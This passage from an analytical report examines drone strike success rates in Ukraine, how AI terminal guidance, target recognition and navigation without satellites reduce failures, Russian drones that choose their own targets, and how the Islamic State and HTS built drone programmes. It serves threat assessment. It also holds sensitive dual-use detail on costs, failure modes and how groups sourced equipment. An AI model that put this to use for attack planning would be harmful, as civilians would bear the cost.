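Most other Ukrainian figures come from interviews with commanders or manufacturers, who give overall rates without a breakdown of causes. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* quotes Robert Brovdi, who then commanded the drone regiment Madiar's Birds and now leads Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. Altman (2025) interviewed Yas (a call sign), the commander of the Azov brigade's drone battalion, for *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*. UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* reports estimates from Oleksii Babenko, founder of the drone maker VYRIY. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026), Pavlo Laktionov, deputy commander of the Nemesis Brigade, discusses larger drones that strike up to 200 kilometres away.

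| Source | Type of drone | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | FPV, radio | 43% | Hits the intended target and detonates |
| Brovdi, in Ukrinform | FPV, both armies | 20–40% | Strikes the target, with the impact recorded |
| Yas, in Altman | FPV, cable | About 50% | A fully working drone strikes its target |
| Yas, in Altman | FPV, radio | Can fall to 30% | Reaches the target |
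| Babenko, in UAS Vision | FPV, cable, up to 10 km | Up to 50% | Reaches the target |
| Babenko, in UAS Vision | FPV, cable, up to 15 km | 10–30% | Reaches the target |
| Laktionov, in Ukrainska Pravda | Mid-range | About 33% | Damages or destroys the target |

Most of these figures fall within the 20 to 50 percent range that Borsari found in Ukrainian sources, but Babenko's estimate for longer flights starts at 10 percent. All of them may be somewhat too high, since units with good results have more reason to give interviews.

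Yas's comparison of radio and cable drones is the closest thing to a real test of the worked example, because nobody can jam a cable. His success rate rises from 30 percent with radio to 50 percent with cable, a gain of two-thirds. Removing all recorded radio failures from Jajcay's log gives a similar gain, from 43 to 68 percent. The match is only rough, because a cable can tear and Yas says that an unskilled pilot will lose many cable drones. Cable drones also made up less than 5 percent of his battalion's drones, so they may have gone to the best crews.

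Babenko's figures are much worse, and they suggest that a drone immune to jamming can still fail most of the time. He says the success rate depends on the unit and the manufacturer. Citing intercepted radio traffic, he puts the Russian success rate at 80 percent for flights of up to 20 kilometres. If that is even roughly right, the difference must come from better drones, better crews or easier conditions, because jamming cannot explain it. But the soldiers on the radio may have exaggerated, and Babenko is a manufacturer with products to sell.

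National statistics are harder still to interpret. *Game of drones*, from OSW, a Warsaw research institute that studies Eastern Europe, repeats estimates that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. It also repeats an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of both sides' drones in 2024. If jamming did stop 75 percent, no more than a quarter could have hit anything, so the 70 percent accuracy figure must leave out jammed drones or describe only some units. Using a different measure, OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets.

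Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit* reports 832,000 combat sorties by the Unmanned Systems Forces in the last seven months of 2025, or about one target hit for every five sorties. For February 2026, Militarnyi's *Syrskyi* reports 293,800 drone missions and Pohorilov's (2026) *Ukrainian drones hit over 105,000 Russian assets in February* reports 105,200 targets hit, or more than one target hit for every three missions. Neither ratio is a hit rate, because the totals do not separate attacks from other flights such as reconnaissance, and several drones may have struck the same target.

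Better data probably exist. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that a central system replaced paper forms in early 2026 and has recorded drone missions and their results since then. If the system also records why missions fail, the ministry could repeat Jajcay's analysis for the whole army.

### Faulty and outdated drones

Jajcay blames many of the take-off faults on cheap parts and on the many small assembly lines that each work in their own way. OSW describes the same problem across the country. Many private producers started in makeshift home workshops, and the Unmanned Systems Forces now fly more than 250 models of uneven quality. In December 2024 the government began to require certification to enforce technical standards, but this also slowed purchases and created new opportunities for corruption.

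Units have set up their own workshops to check and modify drones. In LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025), a sergeant in the Third Separate Assault Brigade says that the brigade checks every drone it receives and has to modify half of them. Technicians often just adapt a drone's radio equipment to local conditions, and other drones have gone out of date in storage, so needing modification does not mean a drone is defective. One battalion commander explained that a brigade with 10,000 identical drones might fly a hundred successfully before the enemy found a countermeasure, leaving the rest in the warehouse until someone refitted them.

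*Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking* (Haladei, 2025) reports a higher estimate from Serhii Sternenko, who runs a large drone charity. Sternenko blames deliveries that take one to six months and a General Staff that orders the wrong models. His charity is an alternative to state supply, so he has a reason to stress the state's failures, but his figure is close to the brigade's 50 percent.

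Defects and obsolescence affect armed groups differently. A drone becomes obsolete quickly only if an enemy keeps adapting to it, which a poorly defended target will not do. Every user has to deal with defects, but an army with workshops and spare parts can do so much more easily than a cell can.

Even a professional army had a lot of trouble integrating the early cable drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes a period when manufacturers supplied drones, cable and control stations separately, so soldiers had to assemble them by hand. An officer in the Khartiia brigade recalls that many of these drones "crashed for no obvious reason". Manufacturers later began delivering complete systems, although quality still varies from batch to batch. One crew's vehicle made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. This history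 supports the view that integration is a serious obstacle for groups that do their own engineering, but it also shows that a manufacturer can remove much of the obstacle for all its customers at once.

Some drones hit their target but fail to detonate. This happened in about 10 percent of Jajcay's sorties, or nearly one hit in five. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems* reports Brovdi's complaint that poor warheads forced his crews to use six long-range drones on a building that should have needed two. These warheads came from an established arms industry. A group that had to improvise its own would probably do worse, and better guidance would not solve the problem.

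### Pilots

Ukraine's standard course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, according to Jajcay, who doubts that its graduates are very good. Most of the pilots he met had skipped it and learned on the job. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that some soldiers were still learning on the job in spring 2026. In The Irish Times' *Ukrainians and foreigners train for drone warfare at Kyiv’s Killhouse academy* (2025), an instructor at a Kyiv drone school said that graduates of the advanced course might not be ready for battle the next day, but would be ready to join a unit and continue training there.

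Laktionov says people can learn the basics of mid-range drones in 30 to 60 days. However, his operators usually already have experience with simpler aircraft, and some people never learn to use the mid-range drones.

The soldiers Steckler cites say it takes about three months to become minimally effective, which is consistent with a short course followed by practice in a unit. The practice may be harder for others to copy. A new Ukrainian pilot works beside experienced ones, can crash some drones while learning, and sees the results of dozens of real missions. An insurgency that holds territory could offer similar practice. Someone working alone could use a simulator but would have no one to explain why an attack had failed.

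The effect of pilot skill is harder to measure. *Teaching Humans in the Loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a report from the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success. It is not clear what this means, because a mission succeeds only if several steps all work. Even a perfect pilot fails if the battery is dead, so no step has a fixed percentage share of the success.

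Differences between crews are better evidence. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander proposes “Standard-10” for every strike crew in country*, the average Ukrainian strike crew makes about three confirmed kills a month. Crews in the Unmanned Systems Forces average 15.2, and those in Brovdi's old unit average 30.6. Brovdi argues that ordinary crews could reach ten a month by adopting the best crews' practices, without more equipment, training or people from Western partners.

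He may be right that organisation explains much of the gap. Reported success rates differ by a factor of two or three between units, so these rates alone cannot explain a tenfold difference in kills. The best crews must also fly more often, get better information about targets, or both. These crews may also have better drones and busier sectors, and monthly totals cannot separate these advantages from skill.

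### Weather and supply

Wind, rain, snow and fog kept Jajcay's team from flying. So did darkness, which lasts 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter, because few of the team's drones had night vision. Laktionov says weather is the only thing that can really disrupt his brigade's planned strikes. These conditions probably matter much less outside a war, because a terrorist who can choose the day can wait for better weather, while an army has to fight whenever the enemy attacks.

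Laktionov said, when asked, that his brigade's bottleneck was the supply of drones. The brigade had enough pilots for the drones it was receiving and would form more crews if it got more drones. This shortage limits the number of attacks rather than the success of each one, and a log of sorties would not show it. The same is true of many obstacles that an armed group would face before its first flight. Jajcay's team received drones from Ukrainian workshops, orders from its commanders, and help from a navigator who could watch video from other drones. It did not have to find a supplier, avoid the police or locate its own targets.

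### Attacks on undefended targets

Most of the rates above come from a front line crowded with jammers and other drones. For an attack on a place with no such defences, a rough estimate is possible from Jajcay's log. Without enemy jamming, friendly jamming or interference, the chain becomes:

0.75 × 0.84 × 0.81 ≈ 0.51

About half of the drones supplied would then succeed, up from a third. The weakest step would be getting the drone off the ground, and software that keeps a drone flying after it loses its link could prevent very few of the remaining failures. Build quality would replace a problem that AI can ease as the bottleneck for the same crew with the same equipment.

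But the 0.84 chance of hitting the target once the radio problems are gone comes from a team with wartime practice and a navigator. The chance for a non-state group with a beginner pilot could be far lower. If it fell below the group's chance of getting a working drone into the air, piloting would become the bottleneck, and a drone that flew itself would help a great deal. None of these Ukrainian records includes a success rate for untrained people.

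A group attacking undefended targets could also manage with worse equipment. LB.ua quotes Yevheniya Zakrevska, a Ukrainian drone operator who was tired of manufacturers whose products could not fly without GPS. She wrote that flying without it has been normal at the front for years, and told companies that could not accept this to "reorient yourself towards Mexican cartels". She meant it as an insult, but she was probably right about the market, because a drone that is useless near Pokrovsk may work well against people who have no jammers.

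## What AI guidance changed in Ukraine

Jajcay's team flew without guidance software and lost 31 percent of its sorties to enemy jamming. Ukraine and Russia have since installed such software on many drones, and some developers report that about four in five drones now hit their targets. If these reports are right, AI has removed much of the operational friction that small drones face at the front. Good evidence shows that crews want the software, but the evidence on how much it helps them is much weaker.

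### What the software does

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes several causes of failure that terminal guidance reduces. Once the pilot has chosen a target, the drone no longer needs its radio link, so jammers beside the target and hills or buildings that block the signal matter less. The software also compensates for pilots' mistakes and for radio delays, which can reach two to three seconds and make a fast vehicle very hard to hit by hand.

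Automatic target recognition helps a tired or inexperienced pilot overlook fewer targets. Recognition alone does not steer the drone or protect its link to the pilot. But a drone that also has terminal guidance needs a person only to confirm the target, and if a developer removes that step, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon.

Navigation without satellites helps earlier in the flight. The drone compares its camera's view with stored images of the ground, so it can find its way when jamming blocks satellite signals. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. The necessary computers are now small and cheap enough for an expendable drone.

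| Software | Failures it reduces | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Links lost near the target, pilot errors in the final seconds | Links lost much earlier, failed launches, charges that do not detonate |
| Automatic target recognition | Targets that the pilot overlooks | Good decoys, poor visibility, attacks on vehicles that are already wrecks |
| Navigation without satellites | Drones that get lost under jamming | Fog, low cloud, land with few landmarks |

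### Where the 80 percent comes from

The best-known figures are from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but it gives no sortie count or comparison group for these figures.

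The saving in drones may just restate the estimated rise in the success rate. A crew needs about eight drones per success at a rate of 12 percent, and between one and two at 75 percent. CSIS also says strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only if the starting rate was about 20 percent. A rise from 10 percent would have been at least sevenfold.

The standard for success is also fairly loose. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning a drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point, so more hits may not disable proportionally more vehicles.

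How much AI guidance helps depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 75 percent would be about six times the usual rate but only about twice that of skilled pilots. It would also be close to the maximum for a team like Jajcay's, because so many of its charges failed to detonate that even perfect guidance would have produced only about 81 successful strikes per 100 sorties. Either CSIS's 75 percent figure comes from much better drones, or it counts hits whether or not the charge went off.

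The other well-known figure comes from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, an October 2025 summary of a Kyiv Independent investigation, reports preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. It also reports that the module increases mission success two to five times. That range is wide, and a team that already succeeds 43 percent of the time could not even triple its rate.

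The two sets of figures may come from much the same experience. CSIS interviewed The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, and the brigade's figures of 20 and 80 percent are the upper ends of CSIS's two ranges.

A fair test would have the same crews fly with and without the module, on similar days and against similar targets, and would count every drone from launch. Without such a test, part of the gain could have ordinary explanations. A brigade may give a new module to its best crews or save it for clear weather and easy targets. A count that starts when the software locks on to a target also leaves out every drone lost on the way.

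Commanders were less enthusiastic than developers at the time. A Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* article by Hambling quotes the commander of a National Guard drone unit, who goes by Michael. His unit had tried AI guidance "a couple of times" with inconclusive results. The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. Developers claimed that an 80 percent hit rate was better than people could manage, but he said a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could match it.

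Michael's objection may strengthen the case that AI matters. If the software lets an average pilot perform like a very good one, it replaces skill that takes months to acquire. CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That probably covers only the guidance functions, because someone still has to fly the drone to the right place and find the target. As late as August 2026, Steckler judged that most FPV drones were only as effective as their pilots.

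### What the modules cost

According to CSIS, The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. DroneXL puts the price at about $70 and says the module adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, which implies a drone costing $350 to $700, consistent with the usual price of an FPV drone. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, puts the price of the civilian computing module in the Russian drone at several hundred dollars. The Russian module needs more computing power because it has to recognise a target by itself, while the Ukrainian one follows a target that a person has chosen.

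Guidance software that costs $70 doesn't have to work very well to be worth buying. Suppose a drone costs $450 and hits 20 percent of the time, so each hit costs $2,250. If adding the software raised the hit rate to 80 percent, each hit would cost $650. But the software would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate to only a little over 23 percent. Wide adoption is therefore good evidence that guidance helps, but poor evidence that it quadruples the hit rate.

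The price also excludes the work of adapting the module to a particular drone. CSIS reports that fitting a kit from ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month, because each type needs manual adjustment. A group that builds a dozen drones has to do almost as much of this work as a manufacturer that builds thousands of identical ones.

### The HX-2 and its trials

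The HX-2, a loitering munition made by the German company Helsing, is a more expensive kind of AI drone. Its early trials in Ukraine went badly, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) traces the criticism to a German defence ministry presentation of 20 November 2025, which Bloomberg obtained. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, only 25 percent of the drones in one front-line test launched, and Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that jamming also cut the links between drones and their operators.

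Militarnyi also describes a Ukrainian document, reported by the German newspaper Die Welt, in which the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases, or 36 percent. The document lists unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls among the causes of the misses. Fourteen cases are too few to say much about accuracy, since a true hit rate anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent could plausibly produce that result.

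If both figures described the same trial, and all 14 drones had launched successfully, about nine of every 100 drones supplied would have hit their targets. Perfect guidance would have raised that to 25, and a catapult that always worked would have raised it to 36. Launch failures would therefore have reduced hits more than guidance errors, and no improvement in AI could have prevented them.

The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some of the drones in these trials lacked the components for terminal guidance, navigation and target acquisition. That is a failure of supply or integration, but it makes the trials even weaker evidence about AI guidance, because they do not show how well the complete system would have performed.

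Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected the claims of frequent take-off failures and paused orders. The company said more than six Ukrainian units had requested the HX-2, including one that tested the drone and asked for over 1,000 more (Chomsky, *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). It was delivering several hundred a month. Helsing also said the HX-2 had hit rates of 100 percent or very close to it in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and told Kyiv Post it was confident these results would carry over to the battlefield.

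Both sets of results may be accurate. A test range has a prepared crew, a working launcher, suitable weather and a target that has already been located. If a drone hits almost every time there and about a third of the time at the front, most of its failures come from conditions absent from the range. Some later trials were harder. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), which summarises another Welt article, reports that the HX-2 kept working under strong jamming at an exercise in Lithuania but an American reconnaissance drone did not, so the soldiers also used the HX-2 to search for targets.

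In March 2026, a reporter for the German broadcaster DW joined a crew testing the HX-2 near Pokrovsk (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The crew had checked the wind, rain and cloud before choosing the day. The motor failed to start at the first attempt. The crew also had trouble connecting the drone to the ground station, which a sergeant said happens occasionally with this type. After launch, the sky clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew called off the mission. On its next deployment, in better weather, the drone hit a truck.

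The crew's commander said the HX-2, like most drones, was still vulnerable to electronic warfare, but he praised its speed and agility. The crew had a chat group with the manufacturer, Helsing, whose representatives were coming to look at the faults. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown enough front-line missions for a basic assessment, and that the company was adapting the drone to changes in Russian jamming.

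Feedback of this kind had already improved an earlier model, the HF-1, a simpler drone that Helsing developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that the HF-1 also performed poorly at first, but that Helsing responded to complaints and the drone has since hit more than 50 percent of its targets around Pokrovsk. This is one soldier's estimate, and the share of targets hit may be higher than the share of sorties that succeed if crews send several drones at the same target. It is still more credible than a manufacturer's figure, and the same crews saw the earlier poor results.

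The HX-2 may be following the same path. An industry source in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) says that Ukrainian forces have flown thousands of missions with it since October 2025 and that demand is growing. Helsing also reports a "100% strike rate" from three weeks of trials in Portugal, which included moving targets and blocked satellite navigation. The company also has a contract with Germany's forces. According to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026), two German one-way attack drone variants passed live-fire trials in November 2026. Thousands of missions should by now be enough to establish a hit rate at the front, which would be far more useful than another perfect trial result.

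### From test batches to supply lines

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. One Ukrainian manufacturer, which had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw". Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

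This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's report three months earlier that target recognition worked at an average distance of one kilometre in combat. The difference may come from the equipment, since a cheap FPV camera gives software much less visual information than a good digital one. It may also come from who the sources were, since Kateryna Bondar of CSIS warned in the Kyiv Independent's investigation that drone companies need an advantage to sell, and that AI "sounds really cool and sexy".

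The Institute for the Study of War attributes the slow start partly to the AI itself. In early 2024, for example, a Russian Lancet, a loitering munition that could lock on to targets, was filmed turning away from an armoured vehicle at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The institute also cites a shortage of money, computing power and people with experience in AI, and poor cooperation between parts of the government. At that stage, limited AI capability and friction were both holding back a state at war. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which were a quicker solution because they were simpler and already worked.

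Terminal guidance then spread quickly. By October 2025, DroneXL described it as fairly standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, the military journalist Axe (2026) dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and its spread to "middle strike" drones to 2026. These fixed-wing aircraft attack up to about 150 miles behind the front, and from the spring of 2026 they repeatedly hit Russian supply convoys. Axe contrasts this with Jajcay's experience and argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described.

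"Largely solved" may be too strong, because the attacks on convoys depended on more than guidance. Ukraine now produces tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, and some of its drones use the Starlink satellite network, which lets a person control them at long range. According to Rozouvan's source, some Ukrainian users value the HX-2 because it works where Starlink does not. No published figures separate the effect of the AI from the effects of more drones and better links.

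Ukraine went from small batches to widespread use of AI guidance in roughly a year and a half, which suggests that friction does not always take years to overcome. It did so while fighting a war, with a large drone industry and millions of hours of combat video. An armed group is unlikely to match that speed, but it might benefit from the finished product.

The advantage may not last either. In the 5 December *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Kryzhanivska (2026) cites a Ukrainian officer who says that light mid-range drones can no longer disrupt logistics in either country. Heavier models and FPV drones now cause most of the disruption. A group that copied the drones of spring 2026 would have models that their original users had begun to replace, although this would matter only against an enemy that had adapted as Russia has.

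### Russian drones that choose their own targets

Russia has gone further than Ukraine in removing the person from target selection. On 3 July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that AI-enabled Molniya attack drones had appeared in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers. Three days later, one of them killed three people near a petrol station in the city. The Insider reports that, according to Ukrainian officials and to specialists who examined the wreckage, operators sent the drone towards that petrol station and its software then chose what to hit. Developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks.

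Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. The attack also failed by the attackers' own standard. The software could choose a target, but the drone did not get around a nearby building, which a competent pilot might have avoided, and it exploded before reaching the target.

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with drones that, according to Kryzhanivska, used an autonomous guidance system. *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026) reports that ten people died and 59 were injured. Officials and analysts believe some of the drones now select targets, though autonomous guidance could refer to navigation alone, which newer Russian Geran attack drones do using camera images of the ground. Presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that when Ukrainian jamming affects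 a target-selecting drone, the drone's standard program has it keep looking for a target until the fuel runs out, while another program has it strike anywhere. His account appears in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report.

Jamming therefore still disrupts these drones, but it no longer protects the people below. Beskrestnov says in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) that electronic warfare cannot shoot the drones down or redirect them. A drone that is knocked off target and hits another building would be a miss for an army trying to hit a command post, but it may still be a success for an attacker who wants to terrorise a city.

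A precise strike on Kyiv may be guided by a remote pilot rather than AI. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a drone that hit a business centre in the city while a person steered it remotely and a second aircraft overhead relayed the signal. Video of an accurate hit looks much the same whether software or a pilot was in control, so counts of autonomous attacks based on footage alone are likely to be wrong. Kryzhanivska cites an analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using the daytime raids to test and adjust its guidance software. If he is right, the software is unfinished, and Russia's method of improving it requires dozens of jet-powered drones over two days.

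### What the software still cannot do

A small drone has to rely on its onboard computer because jamming may cut its connection to a distant data centre. DroneXL reports that this constraint, more than the software itself, keeps full autonomy "well out of reach" for Ukrainian developers. Steckler says the models usually run on drones have generally stopped improving on leading benchmarks. More capable models can reason about a scene but take too long to decide.

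The Russian attacks of 2026 suggest that "well out of reach" is too pessimistic, at least for crude autonomy. Recognising a propane tank is much easier than understanding a battlefield, and civilian hardware costing a few hundred dollars can evidently attempt the simpler task. How much the computing limit matters depends on how reliable the attacker needs the drone to be.

Poor visibility remains a problem. Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce what cameras can detect, and woodland hides people. The HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk lost a mission because of cloud. Much of Ukraine's more than two million hours of combat video comes from cheap analogue cameras, which makes it poor training material. Bondar says software trained on it can tell a tank from a person but can't tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

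The software is also poor at identifying which targets are worth hitting. The HX-2 can find a vehicle by itself, but its crew's commander told DW that it cannot detect whether the vehicle has already been destroyed. On a road full of wrecks, unsupervised drones would waste many attacks. Having a pilot confirm the target largely solves this problem, which is one practical reason to keep a person involved.

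Ukraine also limits autonomy for moral and political reasons. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces reserve the decision to attack for people. According to DroneXL, Ukraine does not let its long-range drones select targets because they spend so much time above Russian cities. These limits are partly a choice, not just a technical constraint, and other users may choose differently. An attacker indifferent to civilian deaths has much less need for software that can recognise civilians.

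Molfar and AIN argue that using many drones would make up for an algorithm that was wrong 25 percent of the time. That is plausible for Russia, which can send another drone, but less so for a small group with two or three. Such a group would still have reasonable odds if the rest of its equipment worked.

### Less friction, but a large system behind it

The evidence from Ukraine weakens the claim that friction, not AI, limits drone attacks. Jamming was a major cause of failure, and software that costs less than $100 reduces its effect and makes up for some lack of skill. Even if the true gain is a doubling rather than a quadrupling, few other changes to a $500 drone would achieve as much. Fibre-optic cable is one of the few alternatives, but it has its own drawbacks.

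Making AI guidance useful in Ukraine took a great deal of work beyond the AI itself. The American reconnaissance drone maker Skydio sent teams to Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 after Russian jamming defeated its older model. Developers have to keep retraining recognition software because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Ukraine's Lyutyi long-range drone was reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS describes the drone's final approach as mainly manual, and one operator said that for each mission he receives a 15-to-20-page plan from analysts he has never met.

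Much of this support exists because Russia keeps adapting. A group attacking people who have no jammers or decoys would need less of it, and the software would mainly help the group's less skilled pilots. That help could be valuable to beginners, but the Ukrainian figures come from soldiers with training, suppliers and commanders, so they can't be used to estimate how valuable it would be.

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that fully autonomous drones would already be feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that deploying them in large numbers was "a whole different challenge". A terrorist attack is closer to a one-off than to the large deployments an army needs, so the slow progress of armies is not a good reason for comfort. However, he was describing what his own engineers could do with their own product and as many attempts as they needed. A small group without such engineers would have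 to get a finished system from somebody else, and some makers have taken precautions against that. One of Ukraine's most widely used guidance systems requires a secret code before each mission, so anyone who captures a drone without the code cannot use its targeting functions.

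## How organised armed groups built drone programmes

Armed groups have to arrange their own equipment, training and engineers, whereas Ukrainian drone crews can rely on a state for them. The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria, the Houthis in Yemen, and the resistance to military rule in Myanmar all managed this well enough to use drones regularly. Investigators have pieced together how they did it from captured documents, interviews, UN inquiries and the tracing of recovered parts.

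### Long pauses and short bursts

Researchers at the U.S. Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center divide the history of terrorist drones into long quiet periods and short bursts of change. From the 1990s to 2014, many groups saw potential uses for drones, but technical and logistical problems kept most from using them. State-backed groups overcame these problems first. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese group, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004, which showed other groups that it was possible. Hamas also had Iranian help but progressed more slowly, partly because Israel killed some of its key people.

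The Islamic State armed commercial drones in large numbers between 2014 and 2018, without a state sponsor. From 2018 to 2024, by this account, most groups copied its methods, and only the Houthis went well beyond them. The researchers expect the war in Ukraine to start another burst of innovation.

The first quiet period supports the claim that operational friction holds groups back, because groups were interested in drones many years before they could use them. It is less clear that the example of state-backed groups ended that period. The Islamic State did not have Hezbollah's sponsor or its type of aircraft. It mostly used camera quadcopters, which were cheap and good by then, and manufacturers had already automated much of the skill of flying them. This is a precedent for the rival view that software can remove friction quickly once someone sells it in a finished product.

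In the period after 2018, armed groups introduced few new methods, but the number of drone attacks grew enormously in Myanmar, and groups in the Sahel and Latin America also began using drones.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State filmed Syria's Tabqa air base from a drone before capturing it in August 2014. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that forms the group's fighters filled in during 2015 already had tick boxes for "bombing" and "explosive plane". In October 2016, a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the spring of 2017, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. The group took more than two years to progress from filming to regular bombing, but its bombing peaked only about six months after the first deaths.

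Equipment came from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. One purchasing network belonged to two Bangladeshi brothers who ran technology businesses in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. In December 2015 a drone strike in Syria killed one of them, Siful Haque Sujan, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates. The bombing campaign peaked more than a year later, so losing this network evidently did not stop it. Investigators traced nine recovered quadcopters to other sellers, which suggests the group had several sources. The loss may also have mattered less because much of what the brothers bought was probably for a project to counter American drones.

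Many of the people with technical skills were foreigners, including a Tunisian drone developer and two Bangladeshi fighters whose names appear in captured drone files. The group also asked engineers and scientists for ideas online. The work was not very advanced. Rassler cites a description of the group's main modification as something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". Repeating the modification hundreds of times and keeping the drones flying was harder.

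The Islamic State relied on bureaucracy to run its drone programme. A central committee oversaw weapons manufacturing, and a brigade under it issued a four-page form with pre-flight and post-flight checklists and space for comments. C4ISRNET (2017) reports that a researcher in Iraq recovered 21 drone documents, including purchase requests, receipts and permission papers. Only two were completed copies of the four-page form, so the documents are better evidence of what managers wanted than of what most crews did.

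The group could run such a system because it held cities, with their factories, machinery and stocks of explosives. By September 2017, reported sightings of its drones had fallen to seven a month. The group was losing its territory at the time, and its enemies were also trying to block its drones over Mosul, so it is hard to say which contributed more to the drop.

The campaign's effect is also hard to judge. Military officials believed the bombs had killed more than a dozen people in total, a small number for hundreds of attacks. But a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day with drone injuries. The commander of U.S. special operations forces recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". Nobody can calculate a hit rate from the group's videos because, as the Combating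 Terrorism Center warned, they leave out the drones that its enemies shot down and the bombs that missed.

The captured forms deal with training pilots and recording their missions. Nothing in Rassler's account suggests that any of the drones chose its own target.

### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is the Islamist group that controlled much of Idlib, in north-western Syria, and led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Dass (2024) reports in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham’s Drone Force* that the group's drone unit, the Al-Shaheen Brigade, had been experimenting for ten years. An HTS commander said production began in 2019, according to McDonald (2024) in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*. That same year, HTS carried out one of its first recorded drone attacks, against a Russian air base, and Dass counts only six more up to 2023. One Syria analyst estimated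 that the brigade carried out as many as 20 strikes a day during the 2024 offensive.

Friction may not explain all of the five-year delay between production and regular use. A group preparing an offensive has good reason to save its drones and hide what they can do. Rare attacks can also be very deadly. In October 2023, drones killed more than 100 people at a military academy in Homs, an attack most observers attribute to HTS.

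HTS scattered its production across small workshops in houses, garages and converted schools, whereas the Islamic State had a central system. Russian aircraft destroyed one drone facility in May 2023, and by February 2024 the group was reportedly running another. The workshops tested the drones before sending them to the front. Many parts probably came from China through intermediaries, and McDonald names shortages and sanctions as the main complications.

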